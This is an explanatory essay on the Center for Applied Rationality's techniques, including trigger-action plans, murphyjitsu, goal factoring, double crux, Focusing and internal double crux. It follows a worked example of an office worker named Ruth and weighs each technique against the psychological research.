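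In 1982 Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people often make judgements by running a scenario in their imagination. CFAR turned this into a technique to practise. It advised people to ask concrete questions, because vague ones produce clichés, and to ask about matters they have experience of. *Murphyjitsu*, a chapter of the web edition, gives the example of a driver who skids on ice for the first time and slams on the brakes. This feels right because braking has always stopped the car before, but it makes the skid worse. People also have poor intuitions about large numbers, and will give about the same amount to save 8,000 birds as to save 800,000.

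The same chapter opens with the claim that a metaphorical part of the brain keeps track of everything. That is surely too strong, but the exercises rely only on the weaker claim that people often expect things they haven't yet admitted to themselves.

Ruth's plan so far is to "exercise more". When she imagines hearing in three months that she has hardly been to the gym, she isn't surprised at all. She has plenty of experience with her own resolutions, so she should take this reaction seriously. It also shows that she has a goal but no plan. Sabien would tell her to look for the next action, the small step that has to come before all the others. He credits this idea to David Allen's book *Getting Things Done*. For Ruth, the next action is to find out which gyms near her office stay open after seven.

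### Trigger-action plans

A trigger-action plan has the form "when X happens, I will do Y". Sabien explains the thinking behind it with the sphex, a wasp that drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to inspect, and comes back for it. In 1879 the entomologist Jean Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches during the inspection. The wasp dragged it back to the entrance and went in to inspect again, and she did this forty times. Other wasps gave up sooner, but most repeated the routine at least a few times. The behaviour looks like planning but is apparently a chain of separate reflexes.

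Sabien thinks much human behaviour works the same way. People reach for their phones when they buzz and eat chips when someone puts out a bowl. If habits are chains of triggers and actions, a person can change a habit by changing one link, without much willpower.

You choose a goal, find a trigger that will occur anyway, decide on an action to follow it, and rehearse the connection in your imagination. Sabien recommends rehearsing the whole sequence ten times with closed eyes and adding only one or two plans at a time. A good trigger is something you can't mistake, such as the feel of a metal door handle in your palm. "When I go into the building" is too vague for a beginner. The action should be small, so a person who wants to use the stairs more should plan only to look at them.

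CFAR's instructors learned this last rule from a failure. They used to suggest plans such as "take the stairs". *Trigger-Action Planning*, the web version of the chapter, reports that when they followed up with participants, they found that many had instead formed the habit of touching the door handle, taking the lift anyway and feeling guilty all the way up. A glance at the stairs only reminds people that they have a choice. Sabien used the same approach when he owned an expensive elliptical trainer and never exercised on it. He made a point of touching the machine each morning as he left his bedroom, and then found himself thinking in the shower about when he could fit in a run.

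Ruth's first plan is "after work, I'll go to the gym", which has a vague trigger and a large action. She changes it to "when I shut my laptop at the end of the day, I'll put my gym bag on the desk". She also tends to give up on the whole week after missing a Monday, a pattern Sabien calls "failure with abandon". To recover from these lapses, she plans to open her calendar and look at Wednesday when she catches herself thinking that the week is ruined.

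The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer developed these plans in the 1990s under the name "implementation intentions", and many experiments have tested them. CFAR added the emphasis on tiny, optional actions and on plans whose only purpose is to make someone notice what they are doing. These additions slightly weaken the case for the top confidence label, because experiments on plans like climbing the stairs don't automatically support plans like looking at them.

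The plans fail when people don't notice the trigger or don't take the action. Noticing the trigger is harder than the short instructions suggest. One LessWrong reader rehearsed closing a particular door fully every time he used it, and still forgot when he was carrying something heavy, talking to someone or wheeling his scooter through. If Ruth puts the bag on her desk every evening for two weeks but goes straight home every time, the trigger works but she isn't taking the action. Another reminder won't help, because either the action is wrong for her or some part of her objects to it.

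### Murphyjitsu

Murphy's law, that anything that can go wrong will go wrong, is easy to repeat and hard to apply. Sabien cites an experiment in which 37 psychology students estimated how long their theses would take if everything went as badly as possible. On average they predicted 48.6 days and needed 55.5. Murphyjitsu, a cross between Murphy and jujitsu, is supposed to get a more honest answer from the inner simulator:

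1. Choose a goal and write out a plan in enough detail to picture yourself carrying it out.
2. Imagine learning, months from now, that the plan failed, and ask how surprised you are.
3. If you aren't shocked, tell the most plausible story of what went wrong.
4. Add something to the plan that would prevent that failure.
5. Imagine that the improved plan has failed too, and repeat until the news would shock you.

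Ruth imagines a message from the future saying that by April she has been to the gym only twice since January. She rates her surprise at two out of ten. The obvious explanation is the Wednesday meeting that always runs late, so she moves that session to Saturday morning. She imagines failing again, and her surprise rises to four. This time she sees herself stopping at home to change, sitting down and not leaving, so she decides to pack her bag the night before and go straight from work. In the third round she hurts her knee, rests for two weeks and never goes back. She puts a note in her calendar to swim instead during any week when she can't run, and now failure would surprise her quite a lot.

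People seem to give better answers to "why did it fail?" than to "what could go wrong?", although the first question gives them no new information. The LessWrong post *When you already know the answer* explains this with the common experience of remembering a forgotten attachment just after sending an email. Imagining that you have just pressed "send" can remind you of the attachment while you can still add it.

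Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington studied this effect in 1989 and named it prospective hindsight. Gary Klein, who studies how people make decisions, used it in his "premortems", in which team members assume that their project has failed and explain why. CFAR applied the method to personal plans, repeated it, and used surprise to decide when to stop. *Murphyjitsu*, like the 2021 handbook, labels the class "firm", but its introduction also acknowledges that nobody has formally researched the technique as a whole. Research supports some of its parts.

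Sabien offers what he calls rampant speculation about why the technique works. He suggests that our ancestors were more likely to survive if they could quickly produce a good excuse when an angry chief demanded one, so people may have evolved a talent for explaining past failures. If he is right, users should be careful, because a believable excuse may not be the true cause. Ruth blames the Wednesday meeting, but the real cause may be that the gym bores her. Each round also adds a safeguard she has to remember, and a plan may fail because it has too many. Her surprise is also a feeling, and a person who badly wants to finish the exercise can talk herself into it.

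### Goal factoring

So far Ruth has been repairing a plan to go to the gym without asking whether going to the gym is the right choice. In goal factoring, a person breaks an activity into the goals it serves and looks for other ways to achieve them. The technique assumes that people do most things for several reasons, some unspoken, and that these reasons can be separated. Sabien illustrates this with a story of two shoppers who want the last orange at a market. One needs only the peel, for mulled wine, and the other wants to eat the fruit, so both can get what they came for.

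The method starts with an activity that takes a lot of resources or that you do often. Before analysing it, you try to become comfortable with either keeping it or giving it up. You then list its goals and check the list with a "button test", in which you imagine a button that would give you everything on the list without the activity. If you hesitate to press it, the list is probably missing something. Next you brainstorm other ways to meet each goal, one at a time, combine the best of them, and run murphyjitsu on the result.

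CFAR co-founder Valentine Smith applied the method to marking his students' work when he was also writing dissertations, developing rationality seminars and commuting between two cities. He listed what marking achieved, such as giving students feedback, motivating them, and showing that he was competent and cared about them. The button test revealed other goals he had missed. His ideas for replacements included random grades and a course so hard that half the class would quit. Eventually, as *Goal Factoring* describes, he had students work on a problem in black pen for about ten minutes, then correct their work in red pen using a solution on the board. This gave them feedback sooner and left him with much less work.

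Ruth lists fitness, strength and better sleep. She imagines the button and hesitates, because she had also hoped to meet people. She then compares the gym with two alternatives. One comes from an example in LessWrong's *Goal Factoring* entry, in which tennis with a friend replaces both the gym and browsing Facebook.

| Ruth's goal | Gym alone | Cycling to work | Tennis with a friend |
|---|---|---|---|
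| Fitness | yes | yes | yes |
| Strength | yes | a little | a little |
| Better sleep | yes | yes | yes |
| Company | no | no | yes |

No single activity serves all four goals, but tennis comes closest. If she plays twice a week and lifts weights at home once, she meets all four. She still exercises three times a week and no longer needs the gym.

Sabien describes the technique as a plain application of reductionism, the idea that you can fully explain a thing by its parts and how they fit together. Geoff Anders, who founded the research group Leverage, was teaching similar diagrams of goals in 2011. Anna Salamon and Smith taught a version of the technique at CFAR's first workshop in May 2012, in a class called "Microeconomics 1". Anders attended a CFAR workshop as a participant and taught the class himself that November, when it first appeared on the schedule as "Goal Factoring". People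 who were there disagree about whether he brought the technique to CFAR or he and Andrew Critch invented it independently.

Goal factoring can easily become a way to justify quitting. If Ruth already wants to leave the gym, she may write a short list and readily press the button. Smith tried to guard against this by considering throughout that marking might be the best option. Some benefits are also hard to separate from an activity. Ruth might value having kept a promise to herself, and no substitute would give her that. Her new plan also depends on a tennis partner who can cancel, whereas she can go to the gym alone.

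### Resolve cycles

Ruth now has a better plan but hasn't exercised yet. A resolve cycle is a five-minute attempt to solve a problem completely. Sabien admits that CFAR offers it "with a sort of shamefaced shrug", because telling people to set a timer and just solve the problem sounds like advice from someone who doesn't want to help.

You set the timer and try to finish the job rather than plan it. If something remains, you spend another five minutes listing steps that each take five minutes or less, and then do the most promising one. Ruth messages four friends, books a court for Saturday and orders a pair of dumbbells. When the timer rings, nobody has replied. In the second cycle she lists other options, such as asking a colleague who plays or joining the local club's waiting list. In the third she writes to the colleague.

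Kenzi Amodei largely developed the technique while helping participants after workshops. LessWrong members also call it a Yoda timer, which the site's *Five minute timers* entry defines as a period in which you "Actually Try". Sabien suggests that the deadline helps because, for five minutes, people can stop rejecting odd ideas, checking whether the work is still worthwhile and saving their energy for later. He adds that CFAR came up with all these theories afterwards and has tested none of them.

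The technique takes little time to try, which is a good reason to start with it. But someone who books a dentist's appointment in five minutes after putting it off for a year may have succeeded because of the timer, or just because they finally thought about the problem. The technique works best on problems that a person can solve alone with a phone or a credit card. Ruth can't get fit in five minutes. She can buy dumbbells, but the purchase may feel so much like progress that she never lifts them.

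Sabien warns that many people find the cycles tiring and that running too many in a row can wear them out. *Yoda Timers 2*, a post about the same exercise, presents it as much more demanding than an experiment that wastes five minutes at worst. In the post, the timers train "Resolve", the ability to make a desperate effort, and it might be enough to make such efforts all the time.

### Comfort zone exploration

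When the colleague invites Ruth to a beginners' evening at the tennis club, she notices that she doesn't want to go. She was the clumsy one at school, and she dreads playing in front of strangers. Comfort zone exploration is a way of finding out whether to take such a feeling seriously.

CFAR originally called the technique Comfort Zone Expansion, and the early classes drew heavily on exposure therapy, in which patients gradually face more of what they fear until the anxiety fades. *Comfort Zone Exploration*, the web version of the chapter, says the instructors changed their approach because exposure can remove a sensible aversion as easily as a foolish one. It gives the example of former germophobes who are now willing to lick public toilet seats. Participants had also used exposure to push themselves into new behaviour that they later regretted. The instructors therefore added the writer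 G.K. Chesterton's lesson that nobody should remove a fence before understanding why someone put it there. In the chapter's version, a bull gores the heir to a farm when he starts tearing down an ugly fence.

The exercise treats discomfort as possible information. You choose something that appeals to you but feel blocked from doing. You then imagine two futures, one in which you do it freely and one in which you still don't, and stop if either seems unacceptable. Otherwise, you design a small, safe trial, pay attention to what happens inside and around you, and rest afterwards without forcing a decision. The theory is that System 1 learns more from experience than from argument, so you can't simply reason a fear away.

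Ruth decides to watch the beginners for half an hour and to hit a few balls only if she feels like it. She may find that nobody is looking at her and come back the next week, or she may dislike the place for good reasons and play with her colleague on a public court instead. Either way, she will have learned something about a feeling that might have ended the plan.

CFAR added the neutral starting point and the comparison with the explore/exploit problem, a puzzle in probability theory about when to keep using a known option and when to look for a better one. The chapter suggests that the result could be stronger than standard exposure therapy, but it gives no evidence. The comparison is also rather unfair, since a good therapist would first establish that a fear is excessive. Starting from neutrality has a drawback too, because someone with a real phobia who makes one mild attempt and then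 trusts her intuition will probably go on avoiding what she fears.

The choice of trial also matters. Sabien describes a woman named Alex who wonders whether to be more assertive. She walks straight towards groups of people in a shopping mall and, after a few attempts, finds that they move aside. She has learned something about crowds, but it is hard to say how much of it applies to speaking up in a meeting.

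### Hamming questions

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs from the 1940s, used to sit down with strangers in the company cafeteria and ask about their work. He would get them talking about the most important unsolved problems in their field, let them get excited, and then ask, "So, why aren't you working on that?" He made few friends this way, but some colleagues changed the direction of their careers.

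CFAR took a question from science and applied it to a person's whole life: what is your most important problem, and what keeps you from working on it? Sabien suggests asking this a few times a year and offers prompts for people who get stuck. One is to say aloud that everything in your life is fine and that you are on track to meet all your goals, and to notice which part is hard to say. Another is to imagine your life as a novel and ask where the plot drags. The assumption, as with the inner simulator, is that people often half know the answer and have avoided thinking about it.

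When Ruth reaches the statement "everything in my life is fine", she thinks of her job. She works late most evenings and comes home exhausted, and the late meeting in her first round of murphyjitsu was part of the same problem. She keeps the Saturday tennis, drops one of the other sessions for now, and uses that evening to look for another job. She no longer meets her original target of three sessions a week, and the technique gives her no way to tell whether this is her most elaborate excuse yet or a wise change of priorities.

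Ruth might have saved herself some trouble by asking this question first. Asking it can also do harm, because someone who has just named the biggest problem in their life may feel obliged to drop everything else. Sabien responds with a story about the physicist Richard Feynman, who lost his love of physics when he felt he had to work only on important things. He recovered it by playfully studying the wobble of a plate tossed in the air, which eventually led to work that won him a Nobel Prize. Sabien concludes that people should sometimes follow a curiosity they can't justify.

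Sabien says that the class on Hamming questions comes entirely from the one anecdote about Hamming, and that it "neither needs nor would benefit from any sort of formal testing". That is odd, given Yudkowsky's warnings about untested methods. Researchers could test whether people who ask these questions make better choices a year later or only more dramatic ones, even though a question itself can't be true or false. Testing matters more here than for a plan about gym bags, because a participant may change careers over the answer. In one prompt, Sabien asks which changes could multiply a person's satisfaction, or their positive impact on the world, by a hundred or a thousand. For several of CFAR's builders, the answer was already the risk from AI.

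## Techniques for beliefs, disagreements and inner conflict

Ruth, the office worker who wanted to exercise, ended up with a free evening for job hunting. She can't decide whether to leave her job just by planning better, because that depends on what she believes about her prospects and what she wants. CFAR taught other techniques for such questions, some from probability theory and others from psychotherapy. Over the years, the instructors increasingly emphasized the ones from psychotherapy.

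### Calibration and Bayesian updating

A person is well calibrated if about 80% of the things they call 80% likely happen, and likewise for every other level of confidence. To check this, you write down predictions with percentages, wait, and count how many come true. Suppose Ruth makes fifty predictions at 80% and only thirty, or 60%, come true. She is overconfident, and the next time she feels 80% sure she should probably say 60%. Ten predictions would have been too few to show this, because even a perfectly calibrated person who makes ten predictions at 80% gets six or fewer right about one time in eight.

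Stating probabilities as numbers instead of words also prevents some misunderstandings. In the 1950s Sherman Kent of the CIA discovered that his analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report but meant anything from 20% to 80% by it. Sabien's *Double Crux* takes this story from Philip Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*.

A person can be well calibrated and still know little. Sabien describes a bag in which 70% of the marbles are black and 30% are white. Someone who says "70% black" before every draw is perfectly calibrated but doesn't know which colour will come next. Many people asked to guess the sequence of colours include a few whites to make it look right. Always guessing black is right 70% of the time, while guessing white at random three times in ten is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

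Bayesian updating is a way to work out how far new evidence should change a probability. It is easiest in odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Ruth has applied for a job and puts the odds of an offer at 1 to 4, or 20%. The firm then invites her to a second interview. She estimates that firms are three times as likely to invite someone they will hire as someone they will turn down. She multiplies her odds by three, which gives 3 to 4, or about 43%.

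She is still more likely to miss the job than to get it, though the invitation may have felt like a near promise. The arithmetic is easy, but the number three is hard to estimate, and she guessed it. A guess of two would have given her 33%, and a guess of five would have given her 56%. The calculation is useful mainly because it makes her ask how often people who are later rejected get the same good news.

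Leah, who taught and developed classes at CFAR for a year around 2013, told people her job was to teach "defensive driving for your brain". She hoped participants would become more comfortable reasoning under uncertainty. They played prediction-market games, betting on what would happen, and she thought these gave people a better sense of which risks to take. For example, it can make sense to keep trying something that works one time in ten if each try takes little time or money.

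### Double crux

Ruth can test her own forecasts by waiting to see whether they come true. Two people who disagree often repeat their conclusions and never find out why they differ. CFAR's best-known technique for this problem was double crux.

A crux is a belief that another belief depends on, so you would change your mind about the second if the first turned out to be false. CFAR defined a double crux in a 2016 essay. Suppose you believe A and your partner doesn't. A double crux is another statement, B, which you believe and your partner doesn't. If B proved false, you would give up A, and if B proved true, your partner would accept A.

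People who argue to win have a reason to hide their cruxes. Sabien imagines someone burying the one reason that matters in a list of eleven, in the hope that the opponent will waste time on the other ten. But each person knows their own beliefs much better than the opponent does, so two people who want the truth can save effort by telling each other which reasons matter. He sets out the method in five steps:

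1. Find a disagreement. It can be a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%.
2. Define the terms and pick a specific case, preferably a choice between actions.
3. Look for your own cruxes, then compare them with your partner's.
4. Imagine the answer coming out each way, and check whether you would really change your mind.
5. Repeat until you reach something you can check.

Ruth and her colleague Omar disagree about whether to delay the launch of their company's booking app. Ruth says it isn't ready, and Omar says it's good enough. They first narrow the question to whether to launch on 1 March or 1 April, and then each writes a list of reasons. Ruth expects many customers' payments to fail, and the support staff have had no training. Omar thinks payments will nearly always go through, and he wants to launch before a rival does.

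Payments are on both lists, so they try a precise statement, that more than 2% of payments will fail. Ruth believes it and Omar doesn't. He says he would wait until April if it were true, regardless of the rival. She says she would launch in March if it were false. But when she imagines hearing that payments work well, she still wants to delay, because she is more worried about the support staff than she had realised. Omar offers to have the staff trained in February. Ruth imagines the good news again, and this time she would launch.

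They agree to run 1,000 test payments and to delay if more than twenty fail. Before the test, Ruth puts the odds that the true failure rate is above 2% at 4 to 1, and Omar at 1 to 4. Eight payments fail. Allowing for the chance that the test customers were unusual, both judge this result ten times as likely if the true rate is within the 2% limit as if it is above it. Ruth's odds fall to 4 to 10, or 29%, and Omar's to 1 to 40, or about 2%. They still disagree about the probability, but they launch in March because they had agreed in advance what result would justify launching.

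By Sabien's standard, they had succeeded before anyone ran the test, because he counts it as a win when both people accept the same if-then statements and so share a view of what causes what. Such agreement is progress, but the standard makes success easy to claim, because two people can agree on what would settle a question without ever checking the answer.

The method works only if both people think they might be wrong, are curious, believe the question has a true answer and assume good faith. Sabien defends the assumption of good faith with his marble analogy. If most of the marbles are black, you make the fewest mistakes by guessing black every time. Likewise, he argues, most people mostly mean well, so you misjudge the fewest people by assuming good faith every time. This treats every mistake as equally bad, but trusting one swindler may do more harm than doubting several honest people.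 Sabien does make an exception for clear evidence of bad faith.

Sometimes no double crux exists. Omar might have eight modest reasons to launch in March, any five of which would be enough for him. No single fact would change his mind, and CFAR advises people in this position to say so and continue in whatever way seems best. One critic argued that "crux" is at best a new name for a strong consideration, and that anything the word adds makes people reason worse. That seems too harsh for disputes like the one about payments, where one fact decides the matter. But the criticism is a fair warning about questions with many small considerations, because people trained to look for a crux may exaggerate one of them.

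Two people can also have cruxes that don't overlap. If Ruth's decision depended only on payments and Omar's only on the rival, they could check both facts and still disagree. They might also agree on every fact but still disagree because Omar cares less about annoyed customers. People with different standards of evidence, such as a believer who relies on faith and a sceptic, may trace every disagreement back to how anyone knows anything and get stuck there. One of Sabien's readers added that people often trust a cultural consensus that nobody has explicitly justified, so they may have no cruxes of their own.

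For theoretical support, Sabien cites Aumann's agreement theorem, which shows that perfect Bayesian reasoners should agree under idealised conditions. Real people don't meet these conditions. He labels the class "preliminary/tentative".

Users have described several ways double crux can go wrong. One watched people with no medical training use it on a question much like whether a surgeon was cutting correctly. They searched their own heads for a testable belief when they should have opened a surgery textbook. According to CFAR's essay, the method can also backfire with someone who is already angry, because an invitation to discuss underlying reasons "sounds like a trap". It is also tiring, and one beginners' guide warns that people underestimate how much thought it takes, feel insecure and give up.

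According to *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)*, the technique spread mostly by word of mouth and hardly went beyond people close to CFAR, perhaps because it is hard to learn from a written description. In the 2016 essay, CFAR's instructors said their classes were weakest on how to find cruxes. The instructor Eli Tyre developed a preparatory class on this, and CFAR's *May Newsletter* describes a weekend in January 2019 when he and a dozen mentors practised its component skills, such as paraphrasing each other.

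### Focusing

Ruth discovered her worry about the support staff by imagining an outcome and noticing her reaction. To make such checks more reliable, CFAR recommended Focusing, a method from the psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin. *Experiential Focusing and Psychotherapy* (Gendlin, 2012) describes it as turning one's attention inward until a "felt sense" forms, a bodily sense of a whole problem. At first a person may notice nothing, or only a vague tension.

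Gendlin wanted to know why some patients got better in therapy and others didn't. In his account, retold by Sabien in the handbook chapter *Focusing*, the patients who improved often hesitated and corrected themselves. A woman might say that she had fought with her mother about the dishes, then that it wasn't really a fight, then that it wasn't really about the dishes. Patients who arrived with a finished story tended to benefit little. Gendlin thought this difference mattered more than the type of therapy or the therapist's skill. Even if he was right, the hesitant patients may have differed from the others in other ways, so the pattern alone doesn't show that learning to hesitate helps.

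Ruth has not sent a job application for three weeks. She sits comfortably, thinks about the search, and notices a tightness in her chest. She tries a description, which Gendlin calls a handle: "I'm afraid of interviews." She turns her attention back to the tightness, and it hasn't changed. She waits at least half a minute between attempts. "It's like I'm sneaking out" seems closer. When she tries "I'd be leaving Omar alone with the launch", the tightness eases.

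Sabien compares the felt sense to a photograph and the handle to a sketch of the same face. The sketch leaves out nearly everything but can still be a good likeness. He theorizes that people's intuitions contain much accurate information that they can't easily put into words, and that bodily feelings are one way to get at it.

"Accurate" here means true to your brain's sense of a situation, which Sabien notes is not the same as finding the truth. Ruth's relief suggests that she has found out what was bothering her, but it isn't evidence about Omar, who may be delighted to run the launch himself.

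*Focusing-Oriented Experiential Psychotherapy* addresses three obstacles to forming a felt sense: speculating intellectually, being overwhelmed by emotion and attacking oneself. For the first, Sabien advises people who get carried away by a clever explanation to return to what they feel in their bodies. For the second, he
 suggests that people can step back from "rage" to "something in me is feeling rage". This matters because beginners often start with something frightening or traumatic. In *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, Salamon now advises people with a history of mania or psychosis not to attend the workshops.

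CFAR gave Focusing its second-highest confidence label, "firm", and reported that most alumni had found it useful. But the instructors taught a shortened version, which left out two of Gendlin's steps according to one reader who knew the original. Gendlin's research therefore supports the CFAR class only in part.

### Internal double crux

Ruth knows what bothers her about leaving, but she still has to decide. Internal double crux treats an inner conflict like hers as a disagreement between two people, each of whom knows something the other doesn't. Sabien's example in *Internal Double Crux* is a person who wants to go running but also wants to stay on the couch watching Netflix. The wish to run reflects concern for health and long-term goals, while the wish to stay reflects an exhausting week. Dismissing the wish to stay as laziness would ignore that exhaustion.

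You draw two dots on a sheet of paper and give each motive a name it could accept. Then, from the first point of view, you write one thing that the other is missing. You switch sides, admit some truth in what you have just written, and add one new point. You keep alternating until the conflict disappears or turns into a different one. You also moderate, and should give extra help to the side you like less.

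Ruth first names her motives "ambition" and "cowardice", notices that the names are biased, and changes them to "find something better" and "see the launch through". From the first side, she writes that she has come home exhausted for a year. From the second, she admits this and adds that Omar can't run the launch without her. Back on the first side, she grants that he needs her in March, but writes that there will always be another launch. After a few more rounds, her question has changed from whether to leave to when. She decides to apply now and ask for a start date in April.

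The technique shares a name with double crux but works differently. Ruth made each side take account of the other, rather than looking for a single fact that would settle the matter. This is closer to Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy that treats the mind as a set of parts with good intentions. Sabien lists this therapy among his sources.

He also argues that if one part of you wants to run and another doesn't, at least one of them must have a wrong or incomplete picture of the world. That doesn't follow, because running can be good for your health and the couch can be pleasant, and you have only one evening. More information can resolve an inner conflict that comes from a mistake, but when the choice is between two good things, you will have to give one up even if you understand both well.

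The class was labelled "preliminary/tentative" and had no formal research behind it, but some users loved it. In *Internalizing Internal Double Crux*, TurnTrout reported solving several old problems within two weeks, often in under five minutes. The problems included a phobia of bees and flies and a belief that TurnTrout was worth less than other people. TurnTrout thought the changes were permanent, but two weeks was too short to know.

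Salamon had developed a version of the technique herself but came to distrust it. In *Comment reply* (2022), she recalls a man she calls Bob, who had burned out badly while working on AI safety. After a session with her, he happily reported that he was no longer very worried. He went back to the same work and burned out again about a year later. She had several similar stories, and she guessed that the articulate side of a person often overpowered the less verbal side, even when the articulate side was wrong. People could then use the exercise to talk themselves into whatever they already wanted to believe.

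Sabien replied that he had taught the technique about a dozen times to rooms of thirty people, and nobody had reported this problem to him. He added that he had stuck with an older, simpler version while Salamon kept changing hers. Another commenter agreed with Salamon that the exercise can favour the parts of a person that are better with words. Sabien's record provides limited reassurance, because Bob was also happy at the end of his session. Someone who has persuaded himself of something false has no reason to complain until much later, and may never connect the result with a class.

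Bob's second burnout could have had other causes, but Salamon's explanation fits the exercise, which has people write down their feelings as arguments. Ruth can easily list reasons to change jobs, but she may find it harder to explain a vague dread of starting again among strangers.

### Circling

CFAR's staff also spent time on Circling, a group practice. According to LessWrong, people usually sit in a circle, pay attention to each person's emotions, and talk only about what they are experiencing at that moment, especially their reactions to one another. If Ruth joined a circle, she could say that she feels nervous and thinks the man opposite is bored with her, but she couldn't tell the story of her job search. The man might answer that he isn't bored but was thinking about his own job.

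Circling began outside the rationalist community. *Circling*, a 2018 introduction on LessWrong, compares it to meditation and notes that it attracts many New Age and self-help enthusiasts. Discussions of its theory often draw on the Integral Theory of the American writer Ken Wilber. CFAR later used Circling at workshops that recruited people for AI safety.

*Circling as Cousin to Rationality* presents circling as a form of empiricism that deals with people rather than systems. Participants try to stay open to whatever happens instead of steering the conversation towards a goal. Another defence is that to get better at reading other people, you need to guess what they feel and find out quickly whether you are right, and in a circle you can ask them.

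Sceptics doubted that the answers were reliable, since people can be polite or mistaken about their own feelings. They also doubted that a skill learned in a circle would carry over to ordinary conversation. One objected that defenders had given reasons why Circling ought to work without checking whether it did. Researchers could test this fairly easily by showing recordings of strangers to experienced Circlers and to beginners, and comparing how well each group judged what the strangers had said they felt. Another reader with dozens of hours of practice had enjoyed Circling and would recommend it to many people, but thought that, like lucid dreaming, it was interesting and outside the core of rationality.

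### Why CFAR turned from biases to emotions

Leah remembers that around 2013 she and her colleagues at CFAR taught people to treat intuition as a rich source of data, and to sit with conflicting desires instead of forcing themselves to stick to the "right" choice. So it was already misleading in 2016 when, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, a Vice journalist wrote that CFAR teaches people to think "more like computers". By 2021 the handbook had thirteen core classes, including Focusing and internal double crux, and none was named after calibration, Bayes's theorem or a standard bias. CFAR warns in a letter at the front of Sabien's handbook that the number of pages on a topic doesn't necessarily show how much time it gets at a workshop, so it's uncertain how much the workshops changed.

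A good argument for moving in this direction was that people often hold on to false beliefs for emotional reasons. Sabien cites a review by the psychologists David Sherman and Geoffrey Cohen, who describe how people become defensive when criticism threatens their sense of being capable and good. Teaching such people the names of more biases may only give them new ways to criticise their opponents. CFAR also taught a class on "bucket errors", in which someone treats two separate questions as one. For example, a believer may reject fossil evidence because he assumes that without God his friends' lives would mean nothing. He needs to separate the question of whether God exists from the question of whether his friends' lives have meaning before he can look at the fossils calmly.

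A second argument concerned research. Sabien points out that scientists can explain how to test a hypothesis but not how to think of a good one, because that skill is tacit, like riding a bicycle. One staff member said many promising people around CFAR were bad at sensing what others felt. This worried him partly because early research hunches also tend to be hard to put into words. He had looked for help in unscientific places because scientists were likely to share the same weakness. Salamon reports that Focusing gained standing because it sometimes contributed to real progress in MIRI's research.

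Emotion also matters for carrying out plans. At EA Global 2018, a conference for effective altruists, a CFAR speaker said that people should be able to say "It's going to work" and have it be true, which someone who secretly dreads a plan can't honestly say.

Critics complained that CFAR was drifting into therapy or mysticism. One LessWrong member, who valued CFAR and wanted donors to keep funding it, noted that its staff and alumni were exploring enlightenment, chakras and the enneagram, a system of nine personality types. He did not object to a few years of exploration, but he wanted them to produce clear explanations that other people could check, within about five years at most. The staff member who defended the search for blind spots conceded that CFAR had employed a few people who seemed to like Circling for its own sake and sometimes discussed it in unhealthy ways.

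The complaint about therapy is weak by itself, because therapists may know useful things about emotions. The worry about losing touch with evidence is more serious. Ruth can score her forecasts against what happens, and she and Omar could count failed payments, but Focusing and internal double crux end when the user feels relief or stops feeling torn. A comforting mistake can produce the same feeling. So CFAR had good reasons to teach people about their emotions, but it moved towards techniques whose failures are harder to notice. Salamon later agreed that groups like hers risk drifting into "unfalsifiable woo", because people who change how their minds work may damage the judgement they need to evaluate the change.

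In her September 2025 announcement of the new workshops, she writes that some people talk about "auras" or "reincarnation" because the words help them describe a pattern. She adds that these things are not literally real, and that anyone who thinks they are will make bad predictions.

Focusing is the only practice described here that appears in the announcement's list of classic classes. The list omits double crux, internal double crux, Circling and calibration. Salamon introduced it with "probably including", so she may not have meant it to be complete.

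## What psychological experiments show about the techniques

CFAR gave trigger-action plans its highest confidence label and murphyjitsu its second highest, both because of research by outside psychologists. Those psychologists tested simpler exercises than those CFAR taught, and probably few of their volunteers were as keen to examine their own thinking as people who pay for a workshop. But most of the experiments had control groups, and the largest had about 30,000 participants.

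Researchers usually report the results as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If *d* is 0.5, the average person who used the technique did better than about 69% of those who didn't. If *d* is 0.2, the figure is 58%, and if the technique does nothing, it is 50%.

### If-then plans

Psychologists' standard test of trigger-action plans, or implementation intentions, compares three groups. *Changing behavior using the model of action phases* (Keller, Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2020) illustrates it with a maths test. One group only hears about the test, a second also sets the goal of doing well, and a third sets that goal and plans to move on to the next item as soon as one is solved. Since the second and third groups have the same goal, researchers can attribute any reliable difference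 between them to the plan.

Gollwitzer and Sheeran's 2006 paper *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* pooled 94 tests and found an average effect of 0.65. According to Gollwitzer and Oettingen, more than 8,000 people took part. Keller, Gollwitzer and Sheeran later combined six meta-analyses, including the 2006 one. In 2024 Sheeran and two colleagues published a review of 642 tests.

Two of the papers are narrower. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) covers children with an average age of about eleven. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* (Melum and Martiny-Huenger, 2026) examines whether such plans led adults to eat more fruit and vegetables. The last column of the table converts each average into the share of non-planners whom the average planner would beat.

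| Analysis | What it pooled | Average effect | Non-planners beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006 | 94 tests | 0.65 | 74% |
| Keller and colleagues, 2020 | Six meta-analyses | 0.54 | 71% |
| Sheeran and colleagues, 2024 | 373 of the 642 tests, with clear if-then plans | 0.43 | 67% |
| Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026 | 52 results from children | 0.31 | 62% |
| Melum and Martiny-Huenger, 2026 | 12 comparisons of adults' diets | 0.20 | 58% |

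The analyses cover different people and goals, so the table doesn't show a single effect shrinking over time. But the estimate closest to ordinary adult life is the smallest. Melum and Martiny-Huenger think the 2024 figure draws disproportionately on laboratory studies, because Sheeran's team had to know exactly what each plan contained. Researchers usually know this only when they have written the plans themselves, whereas workshop participants write their own.

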